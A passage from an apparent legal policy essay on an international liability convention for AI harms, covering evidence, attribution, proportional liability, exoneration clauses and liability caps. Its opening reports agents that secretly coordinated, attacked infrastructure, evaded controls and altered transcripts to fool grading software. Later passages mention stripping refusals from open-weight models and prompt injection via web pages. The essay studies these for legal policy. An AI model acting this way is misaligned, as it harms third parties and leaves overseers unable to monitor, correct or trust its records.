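The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

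Few factory owners could pay for an investigation like the one that established this. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million message board entries. They also used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

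The transcripts OpenAI first selected covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, a gap that would matter in court. METR noticed it because it could compare the transcripts with the message board, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. A claimant who received only the first selection might never have known what was missing.

Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their own actions, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the grading software. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts it received. A court would therefore want to know which records were reliable.

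METR also had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but it couldn't rule them out. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact confidential information, although METR says it knows of no important redactions beyond those it describes.

The investigation provided much less evidence about the fourth step. METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. METR had also agreed to leave out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the safeguards were adequate. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

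OpenAI has provided some evidence about whether the July attack would have happened anyway. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents using an earlier message board, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. A claimant would argue that stopping it then would have prevented the attack. OpenAI could reply that it rebuilt the affected system in early July and that the agents found a new way around its controls within days.

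OpenAI also retested the models after the incident and found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. This suggests that ordinary safeguards might have prevented the break-in. But the figure comes from OpenAI, which would be the defendant, and a company expecting a large lawsuit might withhold such a result.

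A government may also struggle to get evidence. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over this and other incidents. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

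No court has decided yet whether these allegations are true. The suit is about unfair business practices and public nuisance, and it mainly seeks court orders and penalties, so the court may never determine what caused a particular victim's loss. If California's attorney general can't get the records of a company based in California, a factory owner in another country has little hope of getting them without a treaty.

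### Which agent did it?

Attribution will be harder when agents from several companies work together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents.

Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

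Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI agent's action to the people behind it, from "thick" identification, which tells the agents themselves apart. They want thick identification so that the law can penalise the agent that misbehaved, for example by taking away its money or computing power.

Under a compensation treaty, victims would mostly need to identify the company running the agents, not the individual agent. Hugging Face did not have to know which of the 700 agents did the damage, because OpenAI was running all of them. If the agents had belonged to five companies, Hugging Face would have had to work out which company's agents did what, or rely on a rule that made all five liable.

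The article proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners. The article predicts that the agents in charge would guard the certificate, since a lawsuit could take away resources they need for their goals.

This would work well for agents that borrow money or sign contracts, because the other party can insist on seeing the certificate. It would help much less with break-ins, because an agent doesn't need a certificate to attack a power grid, and OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials. A convention could still require agents that operate power or payment systems to carry a registered identity, which would help trace accidents caused by authorized agents.

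### Making companies hand over evidence

Courts can make proof easier by ordering defendants to disclose records and using rebuttable presumptions, which treat a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, provides for both. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

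Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then provide the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. It can also require the defendant to present complicated material in an understandable form.

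Article 10 keeps the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but adds several presumptions. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have created another presumption for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the court presumes | What could rebut it |
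|---|---|---|---|
| Product directive, Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The product was defective | Proof that the product was as safe as people could expect |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | Evidence that it complied, or was safe anyway |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective | Evidence that something else went wrong |
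| Article 10(3) | The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Evidence of another cause |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Evidence that proof is not so difficult, that the claim is unlikely or that the presumed fact is false |
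| AI Liability Directive, Article 4 | The defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, the breach probably influenced the AI's output, and the output led to the damage | The breach caused the output | Evidence of another cause or, for a high-risk system, that the claimant could reasonably prove the link herself |

Suppose a convention adopted the product directive's rules. The factory owner could use the grid company's records to show that her claim was plausible, and the court would then order the developer to disclose its safety tests. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the model was defective. The court could also presume a defect if A's law required an audit to prevent such accidents and the developer had skipped it.

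The victim would still have to connect the defect to the blackout. The presumption for typical damage relies mainly on similar cases, and blackouts caused by AI agents have no long history. Article 10(4), which covers cases where proof is excessively difficult, would probably help her more. The directive's introduction lists explaining an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty, and she would not have to explain why the system was so hard to understand.

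The developer could rebut this by showing that a transformer had failed before the agent did anything, or that the agent had been running on a rival's model. But the developer may not understand its own model well enough to disprove a defect, so it could end up paying for an accident it did not cause. The directive tries to limit this risk by requiring the claimant to show that her version of events is likely, but it doesn't define "likely". That vagueness, tolerable in a case about an exploding bottle, is much more worrying when $50 billion is at stake.

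The directive would not help either victim in the invented case, because it excludes property used only for work, such as the factory owner's machinery, and purely economic losses, such as the shopkeeper's. Even if a convention copied the directive's rules on proof, it would need a wider definition of damage to cover these losses.

The convention would also need wider disclosure rules. Article 9 applies to the parties in the case and leaves other people's records to national law, so if the factory owner sues only the developer, she can't use it to get the cloud company's logs. Someone with almost no information may also struggle to show that her claim is plausible, as the article requires. To prevent "fishing expeditions", the EU's top court has let judges refuse broad requests in competition cases, where EU law has a similar rule, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

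Another rule in the directive could help victims identify who is responsible. If a victim can't find a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable. A convention could apply this rule to the cloud company in B, which would then have a strong reason to know who its customers are. The rule might be harsh on a cloud company deceived by a customer's false documents, so a treaty could excuse companies that had made proper checks.

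The presumptions in the table help a claimant who knows whose model was involved but can't prove what was wrong with it. None of them identifies the developer.

### Logs and an outside investigator

Disclosure doesn't help victims if nobody kept the records. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires, so a company can't benefit from recording nothing.

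An AI convention could require companies to record which model an agent used, on whose account it ran, and what commands it gave and when. The Hugging Face case suggests storing a copy where the agents can't reach it. Companies should also keep the records for at least as long as victims have to sue. Under the directive, that is three years from when victims learn of the damage, the defect and the liable company. Storing so much would be expensive, and the logs would contain customers' private information. Logging rules wouldn't cover most open-weight models running on private machines.

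Someone then has to read the logs, and air accident investigations offer a model for doing this internationally. Under the rules attached to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built it can take part. Under a similar arrangement in the invented case, D and E would lead, and A, B and C would send experts.

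Aviation investigators are supposed to prevent future accidents without assigning blame. American law keeps the official accident board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. AI investigators would face the same tension between securing cooperation and providing evidence for victims. METR admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions while editing the report.

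A convention could separate investigators' factual findings from questions of blame. Courts would have to accept the findings about what happened and which system did it, unless a party disproved them. Interviews, and opinions about who had been careless, would not be admissible. This approach would suit strict liability especially well.

The investigators would need a right to enter offices and preserve records, rather than depending on an invitation as METR did. Country A would probably object to foreign inspectors reading its developer's secrets. It might accept a small permanent staff with security clearance, but it could still withhold whatever it considered most sensitive.

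### When several developers could be responsible

Sometimes even a good investigation will fail to identify the model. Suppose the agent in C could choose among models from three developers, X, Y and Z, and the deployer kept no record of which one the agent was using when it caused the blackout. X's model handled 50% of the agent's work, Y's 30% and Z's 20%, and all three were equally dangerous.

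In many courts, the victims would get nothing, even though one of the three defendants certainly supplied the model. Victims normally have to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%. The probability for X is exactly 50%, and for the others it is lower.

Joint and several liability, which Porcaro suggested for hosts and users, avoids this problem. The victims can collect the $50 billion from whichever companies have the money, and those companies can then argue with the others about their shares. The EU's product directive uses this rule when two or more companies are liable for the same damage.

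Making each company liable for the full loss is harder to justify when only one of them did anything harmful. California's Supreme Court allowed this in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), after two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and nobody could tell whose shot injured him. The court made both pay unless one could show that the other was responsible. Both hunters had been careless, but a developer that did 1% of the work might owe $50 billion without having done anything wrong.

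Under market-share liability, each company pays only part of the damages, in proportion to its share of the market. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered the claims of women who had developed tumours after their mothers took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later the women could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken.

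The court allowed them to sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay the percentage of the damages that matched its own share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. If L is the total loss and s is a company's market share, the company owes:

**s × L**

X would therefore owe $25 billion, Y $15 billion and Z $10 billion.

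Proportional liability replaces the market share with p, the probability that the company caused the harm:

**p × L**

When the models are equally dangerous, p equals s and the bills are the same. When they aren't, the court can adjust for r, the risk of a blackout for each hour that a model is in use:

**p = (s × r) ÷ (the sum of s × r for all the developers)**

If Z's model is six times as risky per hour as the other two, the weights become 50 for X, 30 for Y and 120 for Z.

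| Developer | Share of the work | Owes if the models are equally dangerous | Owes if Z's is six times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Y | 30% | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Z | 20% | $10 billion | $30 billion |

Basing liability on risk as well as market share gives developers a better reason to be careful. Under plain market-share liability, a developer with half the market could make its model much safer and still owe half the cost of every untraceable accident, including those a rival's model caused. But somebody has to estimate how risky each model is, and companies would spend heavily on experts to argue that a rival's model was the dangerous one.

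The same approach can cover doubt about whether AI was involved at all. If the court thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent caused the blackout and a 20% chance that the grid failed by itself, it can multiply each bill by 0.8. In the equal-risk case, X, Y and Z would owe $20 billion, $12 billion and $8 billion.

Critics object that awards proportional to the probability of causation give victims 80 cents per dollar when the correct award is either everything or nothing. If courts estimate the probabilities well, developers still face roughly the right expected cost before an accident, so they have good incentives. The argument that such awards are fair is weaker, because overpayments and underpayments might even out across thousands of small claims but won't after a single blackout.

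The choice of rule also determines who bears the loss when a company can't pay. If X, Y and Z can each pay at most $10 billion, the victims collect $30 billion under either joint or market-share liability. If Z can pay $40 billion instead, joint liability gives them the full $50 billion, because Z has to cover what X and Y can't. Market-share liability still gives them only $30 billion, because Z owes only its own $10 billion share.

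Britain faced this question with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In 2006, its highest court decided that when several employers had exposed a worker, each should pay only for its share of the risk. Many of the other employers had gone out of business, which left victims without full compensation, and within months Parliament made each employer liable for the full amount. Friedman's plan for developers to cover each other's unpaid losses also favours victims, but it applies when courts know who caused the harm.

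### Where market shares break down

DES pills from different companies followed the same formula, which made it reasonable to assume they were equally dangerous. AI models differ in their abilities, training and how reliably they stay within limits. Two versions from the same developer can behave very differently, and one agent may use several models for a single task.

"Market share" could also mean several things. The invented figures below show how much depends on the definition.

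| Developer | By usage (50%, 30%, 20%) | By revenue (30%, 30%, 40%) | By computing power (40%, 20%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $25 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Y | $15 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Z | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Revenue is easy to check, but using it would charge more to companies with expensive products, whether or not those products are dangerous. Usage is closer to the number of chances each model had to cause harm, though an hour spent writing poems carries less risk than an hour spent controlling a power station. Measuring computing power would include models that a company uses only internally. This matters because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers and therefore no market share in the ordinary sense.

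A treaty would also have to specify which country's market to measure. X might supply half the world but hardly anyone in D, where the blackout happened. The agent came from C, so its deployer's records of which models the deployer used would be better evidence than sales in D.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Suppose copies that strangers downloaded and altered account for 40% of the agents that could have caused the blackout. If the original developer pays that share, it pays for the effects of changes it never saw. If nobody pays it, victims are left with $20 billion in uncompensated losses. If the other developers cover it, they pay for a product they don't sell and that may be taking their customers. Stolen models create the same problem, except that the developer never chose to release them.

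Proportional liability, based on evidence of how likely each model is to have caused the particular accident, is a better starting point than market shares. A convention could fall back on dividing liability by how much each model was used when the models were about equally risky and only a few could have caused the accident.

### Paying without naming anyone

A compensation fund could pay the factory owner without anyone having to identify the developer. The EU's product directive lets member states use similar schemes at national level, preferably without public money, when nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

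In the illustrative scheme from earlier, neither the developer nor its insurer would pay, because nobody would know which developer to charge. The industry fund and the states would still provide $15 billion, or 30 cents per dollar of loss. The factory owner would get $600,000 for machinery worth $2 million. If X, Y and Z each paid $10 billion under market-share liability, she would get twice as much, but perhaps only after years in court.

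A fund would also cover harm from open-weight and stolen models. Its main weakness is that a flat levy does little to deter companies from causing harm. Companies might even keep worse logs, so a treaty should penalise missing records separately.

A fund would attract bad claims too. If it compensated for blackouts caused by AI but not for ordinary ones, a grid company with old equipment would have a reason to blame an AI agent. The fund would still need investigators to confirm that an AI system was involved and caused the damage.

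The fund could pay victims first and then claim against the developers itself, using proportional liability if it couldn't identify which one caused the harm. It would have the money and expertise to argue with X, Y and Z over their shares of the liability, and the factory owner could replace some of her machines in the meantime.

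## Should developers be excused for war, terrorism or deliberate misuse?

A developer may admit that its model caused the blackout and still refuse to pay. Most liability treaties contain an exoneration clause, which frees the liable party when the harm had a listed cause, such as war. If a foreign army's hackers or a criminal gang had used the agent to attack the power grid, the developer in A would want a clause like this.

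Operators ask for these clauses because they can't defend a reactor or an oil tanker against an army. Insurers ask for them because a war can hit thousands of policyholders at once, and past losses are a poor guide to the next war. A clause that matches the usual insurance exclusions also keeps the operator from owing damages that no insurer will cover. But the factory owner in D would lose her claim against the developer for her ruined machinery.

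### What the treaties excuse

The nuclear treaties excuse war but not terrorism. The main oil spill treaty excuses both, although a companion treaty created a fund that still pays the victims of terrorism. The wording in the table comes from the Paris text published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2023), the IAEA's *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997), an IAEA explanatory text, and IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025).

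| Treaty | War | Natural disaster | Deliberate act by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, as revised in 2004 | Operator not liable for an incident "directly due to an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, or insurrection" | No exception | No exception |
| Vienna, 1963 | Same four causes | Operator not liable for "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", unless national law differs | No exception |
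| Vienna, as revised in 1997 | Same four causes, if the operator proves one of them | No exception | No exception |
| Oil liability convention, 1992 | Owner not liable if he proves "war, hostilities, civil war, insurrection" | Owner not liable if it was "exceptional, inevitable and irresistible" | Owner not liable if the damage was "wholly caused" by a third party's act "done with intent to cause damage" |
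| Oil fund convention, 1992 | Fund does not pay | Fund pays | Fund pays |

No nuclear convention excuses an operator for terrorism, as Tran says. She also says the Paris Convention rejects an exemption for armed conflict, but Article 9 contains one. The 2004 revision removed only the exception for natural disasters, which matters little for AI because such disasters seldom make a model dangerous.

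The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary, explains that operators remain liable for what outsiders do, foreseeable or not, because operators can take whatever precautions exist, "whereas potential victims have no way of protecting themselves". Operators are exempt from liability for acts of war because war is the responsibility of the state as a whole. Terrorism is not on the list of exemptions, so the operator stays liable for it "whatever its scale".

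The word "directly" also limits the exception. Castelli, in *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint*, describes the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which has operated under military occupation and repeated shelling. An accident there would clearly qualify for the exception if a shell broke open a reactor, but might not if exhausted staff made a mistake in the third year of the occupation.

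Both systems also exclude some military activity. The revised Vienna Convention does not cover installations used for non-peaceful purposes, and the oil fund does not pay for spills from warships. If an AI treaty copied these rules, people harmed by a defence ministry's model could not claim compensation under the treaty.

A victim's own conduct can reduce her compensation too. The nuclear treaties allow this only if she acted with gross negligence or intent, and only if national law permits the reduction. Under the oil treaty, ordinary negligence is enough. The grid company in D, which had ignored warnings about its defences, might therefore lose part of its compensation, while the factory owner would keep all of hers.

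### What these clauses would do for AI

Nobody intended the blackout in the invented case, so none of these exceptions would help the developer. Suppose instead that a criminal gang rents access to the model and tells an agent to attack the grid.

Under the nuclear wording, the developer still pays, so victims in the earlier illustrative scheme receive the full $20 billion, or 40 cents per dollar of loss. Under the oil wording, the developer and its insurer could avoid paying their $5 billion, leaving the fund and the states to provide $15 billion, or 30 cents per dollar. Without a fund, the states' $5 billion would cover only 10 cents per dollar. If the cause was war and the drafters had also excused the fund and the states, the victims would get nothing.

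The oil exception is narrow because it applies only if an outsider "wholly" caused the damage. The factory owner could argue that the developer contributed to the blackout by ignoring signs of the gang's activity for weeks. The court would then have to examine how careful the developer had been, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. The burden of proof would still fall on the developer, not the factory owner.

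### Who should pay for misuse?

Much of the harm that people fear from AI involves someone misusing it. Tran's list of cross-border threats includes cyber sabotage, coordinated disinformation and terrorists exploiting AI-enabled infrastructure. In many such cases, the developer could blame a third party who intended the damage. An exception for third-party acts could therefore excuse developers from liability for many of the disasters that make people want a treaty, leaving victims to sue wrongdoers who would often be penniless or impossible to find.

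The exception would also weaken the developer's reasons to prevent misuse. Suppose criminals have a 0.1% chance each year of using the model to cause a blackout, and a monitoring system costing $4 million a year would halve that chance. A developer that would owe $10 billion for the blackout would buy the system, because it would cut expected losses by $5 million a year. If the treaty excused the developer for crimes by others, buying the system would save it nothing.

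Developers can reasonably object, however, that courts don't normally make a carmaker pay when a bank robber uses its car to escape. A nuclear operator guards one site, whereas a developer may have millions of customers, and a request to find weaknesses in a power company's software could come from an attacker or from the company itself. A developer that had to pay for every crime committed with its model might refuse legitimate security work. Criminals could also switch to a model from a country outside the treaty, and the developer's precautions would then burden its honest customers while protecting few people.

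The nuclear reasoning is still fairly persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer, unlike the factory owner, can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. The reasoning is less persuasive once someone else has the model's parameters.

One compromise would excuse developers only for misuse they could not have foreseen. This would cover very little, because developers already test their models for help with hacking and biological weapons and could hardly call either unforeseeable. It might also discourage testing, since the test records would be written proof that the developer had foreseen the misuse. Courts could avoid this by asking what a competent developer would have foreseen.

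Another proposal would excuse a developer that proves it had reasonable safeguards against the kind of misuse that occurred. This gives developers a reason to build the $4 million monitoring system and is fairer to a company that did its best. But it replaces strict liability for misuse with a negligence test, and the factory owner has no claim against a developer that passes.

The oil treaties suggest a way to protect victims if developers are excused. When an attacker sinks a tanker and the shipowner is not liable, an international fund pays the victims and can try to recover the money from the attacker. According to IOPC Funds, the funds have over 120 member states and have paid about $1 billion in nearly 160 incidents. But their compensation limits are low for AI. Even with the optional third layer of compensation, victims of one spill can receive at most 750 million SDRs, or about $1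 billion.

Aviation has a less encouraging precedent. The *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009), from the UN aviation agency ICAO, covers only attacks involving aircraft, such as hijackings. It combines operator liability with an international fund and rules for recovering money from others. It has never taken effect. According to ICAO, it needs 35 member states whose airports together handle at least 750 million departing passengers a year. An AI fund would probably do better if it covered misuse along with ordinary accidents, as the oil fund does, because states would have more reasons to join.

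The best arrangement probably combines the last two ideas. The fund and the states would pay the victims their 30 cents per dollar without waiting to learn how good the safeguards were. The developer would then owe its $5 billion unless it proved that its safeguards were reasonable. If it had recklessly ignored the danger, it could also lose its cap, as a shipowner does under the oil treaty for personal recklessness.

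### When a state steals the model

Suppose intelligence officers from another state, F, steal the model's parameters and use them to black out D and E. If F and D are already at war, the nuclear wording probably excuses the developer. An isolated attack in peacetime is a less clear case, because lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack alone amounts to armed conflict. The oil wording would help the developer even in peacetime, since F's officers intended the damage. The victims would reply that poor security made the theft possible.

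The usual argument for excusing liability for war damage doesn't fit this case well. When war damages a reactor, the government of the country at war can spread the loss among its taxpayers. But A may be at peace with everyone, and people in D had no say in how well the developer guarded its model. A convention could deny the war exception to developers that broke its security rules.

The fund would also need wider rights to claim than a nuclear operator has. The IAEA confirms that an operator normally can't claim against a deliberate wrongdoer's employer. F's officers are unlikely to have $15 billion, so the fund should be able to claim against F itself. F would probably plead immunity, though, and the governments of D and E might have to take up the claim.

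All this depends on showing that F was responsible, and insurers have already fought over the same problem. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, some of which refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion required military action. The remaining insurers settled in early 2024, before the state's highest court heard the case.

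Starting in March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. An attack that caused a national blackout could easily qualify. Policies must also set out how the insurer and the customer will decide which state was responsible. Model clauses published in 2021 by the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, give most weight to the view of the government of the country where the affected computers are.

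In an AI treaty, that rule might discourage D's government from publicly blaming F, because doing so could deprive its own citizens of their claims against the developer. A's government would have the opposite incentive, because blaming F could save its developer $5 billion. Neither government should have the final word. The developer should have to prove to a court that the exception applies, using independent investigators' findings where possible, and the fund should pay while the dispute continues.

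A court might also find that the attack was not war and hold the developer liable, while an arbitrator finds that a state was behind it, so the insurer owes nothing. The developer in the invented case could still pay $5 billion from its own assets, but a small deployer could not. Trout expects developers' ordinary policies to exclude war-like acts. A treaty could allow compulsory policies to exclude only what the treaty excuses, though insurers might then not sell them without government backing.

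### When a terrorist removes the safeguards

Suppose a terrorist downloads an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and uses it to attack the power grid. The developer would have to pay under the nuclear wording, but probably not under the oil wording, because the terrorist intended the damage and deliberately removed the protections.

A test of reasonable safeguards works poorly for models with published parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can often remove the model's refusals with a little extra training, so a developer shouldn't get much credit for protections it knew would not last. It is more useful to ask whether publishing the model was reasonable. A developer has a weak case for being excused if it never tested the model without its safeguards, or if it found that the model could help attack a power grid and published it anyway.

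The case for excusing the developer is stronger if careful tests found nothing alarming and the terrorist later made the model dangerous with tools that did not exist when the developer published it. The victims would still deserve compensation, and the fund is the obvious source, since the terrorist almost certainly can't pay.

### When nobody intended the harm

In the original version of the invented case, the agent causes the blackout on its own, so the developer has no state or criminal to blame but might try to blame the agent. An agent that deliberately disables a power station to finish its task looks a little like a third party acting with intent, especially if the law has given it a separate legal identity, as Arbel and colleagues propose with their A-corps. A convention should state that an AI system, or a company run by one, never counts as a third party for this purpose. Otherwise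 the developer's excuse would become stronger as its models became more independent.

A developer should also not escape liability by comparing its system's unexpected behaviour to an "irresistible" natural event, because it chose to build and release a system it did not fully understand.

Many real cases would involve both a customer's instructions and harmful actions the customer didn't request. A customer might ask an agent to collect a rival's prices, and the agent might break into the power company to get more computing power and cause a blackout. The customer didn't intend any damage, so even the oil exception would not apply. If he had asked the agent to deface the rival's website, he would have intended some damage, but the victims could argue that he did not "wholly" cause a blackout he never asked for.

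The hardest case of deliberate misuse is one in which a third party hides instructions on a web page and an AI agent reads and follows them. The third party intended the harm, but the agent's tendency to follow such instructions is a weakness in the product. A developer that knew about this weakness and sold the agent for work on power grids should not be excused from liability because someone else carried out the attack.

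## Should meeting safety standards reduce liability?

If the developer in A had passed every recommended safety test before its model caused the blackout, it would argue that it should owe less than a rival that skipped them. Governments might agree, because a promise of lower liability could persuade companies to accept audits they would otherwise refuse.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts policies on harm from AI agents by how they treat liability. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity in exchange for precautions such as outside audits, and the net is a scheme that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. The report leaves out catastrophes, so its case for immunity may not hold for a loss as large as the blackout.

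### Four ways to link liability to standards

| Rule | What the developer gains | What the victim loses | Reason to do more than the standard requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence for developers that comply | It owes nothing | Her whole claim against the developer | None from liability |
| Presumption of due care for developers that comply | The court assumes it was careful | Her case, if she can't rebut the presumption | Some, because she might rebut it |
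| Cap only for developers that comply | It knows the most it could owe | Anything above the cap | Some, because an accident still costs it up to the cap |
| Presumption of fault against developers that don't comply | Only the chance to avoid the presumption | Nothing | About the same as under ordinary negligence law |

The two presumptions affect a victim's claim only where liability depends on fault, so a convention based on strict liability could use only the defence or the cap.

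A presumption of due care may also change less than it seems, since a victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. In practice, though, she would have to persuade the court that the developer's safety certificate was worth little, probably with expensive expert evidence.

Haykel suggests a presumption against developers. If a victim showed that an agent injured her by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the developer would be liable unless it proved otherwise. Where no standards existed, the developer would have to show that it had reasonable safeguards. Like Trout, he thinks developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else.

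A liability cap or a complete defence can give a developer a reason to meet a standard it would otherwise ignore. The developer in A expects to lose $10 million a year from the blackout, or 0.1% of the $10 billion it can pay. Suppose that meeting a standard costs $6 million a year and halves the risk. That saves the developer only $5 million a year, so it won't comply without a further reward. If complying also caps its liability at $5 billion, its expected liability falls to $2.5 million. That saves it $7.5 million, so it complies. It would also comply in return for a complete defence, which would save it the full $10 million.

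Suppose that another $1 million a year would halve the remaining risk. The developer with the cap would spend the money because it would save $1.25 million, but the developer with the complete defence would save nothing and so wouldn't spend it.

A treaty could make safety standards compulsory, which would reduce the risk without reducing anyone's compensation. The case for rewarding compliance with lower liability is therefore strongest where states can't agree on compulsory rules or can't enforce them.

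### What the factory owner would get

The table applies the defence and the cap to the illustrative scheme from earlier, in which the industry fund pays $10 billion and the states pay $5 billion.

| Rule | Developer and its insurer pay | All victims receive | Factory owner receives for $2 million of machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence, developer complied | Nothing | $15 billion | $600,000 |
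| $5 billion cap, developer complied | $5 billion | $20 billion | $800,000 |
| Either rule, developer did not comply | $10 billion | $25 billion | $1 million |

The fund makes the complete defence look kinder than it is, because victims without a fund would get only 10 cents per dollar.

Haykel also describes a narrower shield, which would protect a developer only from claims by the businesses and users that chose its product. The deployer in C would lose its claim, but the factory owner would keep hers because she never agreed to the risk. This is fairer than a complete defence. However, developers can already limit much of what they owe business customers by contract, so they might not accept demanding audits in exchange for this shield.

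He also suggests that immunity could require both passing an audit and joining a no-fault compensation scheme. A convention could likewise offer its cap only to developers that had paid their share into the fund, since officials can check a payment much more easily than a model's safety.

### How shipowners lose their cap

Maritime law caps shipowners' liability without first requiring proof that they met a standard, but removes the cap for very bad conduct. Under the 1976 convention on limiting maritime claims, an owner loses the cap if claimants prove that it caused the loss through its own act or omission, either intentionally or "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". A 1957 convention had removed the cap for the owner's ordinary fault. States accepted the 1976 test, which is harder for claimants to meet, partly in exchange for higher caps.

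Only the shipowner's own act can remove the liability cap. When a company owns the ship, courts usually look at the people who run the company. A captain's reckless steering therefore doesn't remove the cap, but sending out a ship that the managers know is unsafe might.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be executives who release a model after tests show it attacks power systems and the safeguards don't stop it. Executives who switch off monitoring to save money after several break-ins, or who hide a failed test from an auditor, might also qualify. Staff on duty who wrongly decide to let a test continue after an alert probably wouldn't.

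If AI developers lost their liability cap only when they knew that damage would probably result, some reckless developers would keep it. A developer might knowingly accept a 1% chance of a $50 billion blackout. Most people would call that reckless, but the developer would keep its cap because it didn't know that a blackout would probably happen. A developer that never tested its model would know even less about the danger, so it could keep its cap too. An AI convention should remove the cap from any developer that consciously ignored a serious danger it could have reduced at reasonable cost, or that skipped a required test.

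A looser test for removing the cap would mean more lawsuits over what executives knew. It need not deter insurers, though. Under the main oil spill treaty, the insurer can still limit its own liability even if the shipowner loses its cap. The fund should probably bring the claim to remove the cap, because few victims could afford the investigation.

A treaty could combine the two approaches. A developer would get the liability cap only if it proved that it had met the standard, and claimants could still remove the cap by proving recklessness.

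### What lawmakers have tried

California's SB 813 originally included a complete defence, but it became law without one. Under State Senator Jerry McNerney's version of March 2025, the attorney general would choose private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone or damaged property, victims could recover damages only for intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that notices serious problems with certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also warned that companies using certified models would have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm on purpose.

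Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to keep up and that independent experts could keep standards current. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the voluntary scheme as predictable and flexible but warned against deciding too early who should certify companies.

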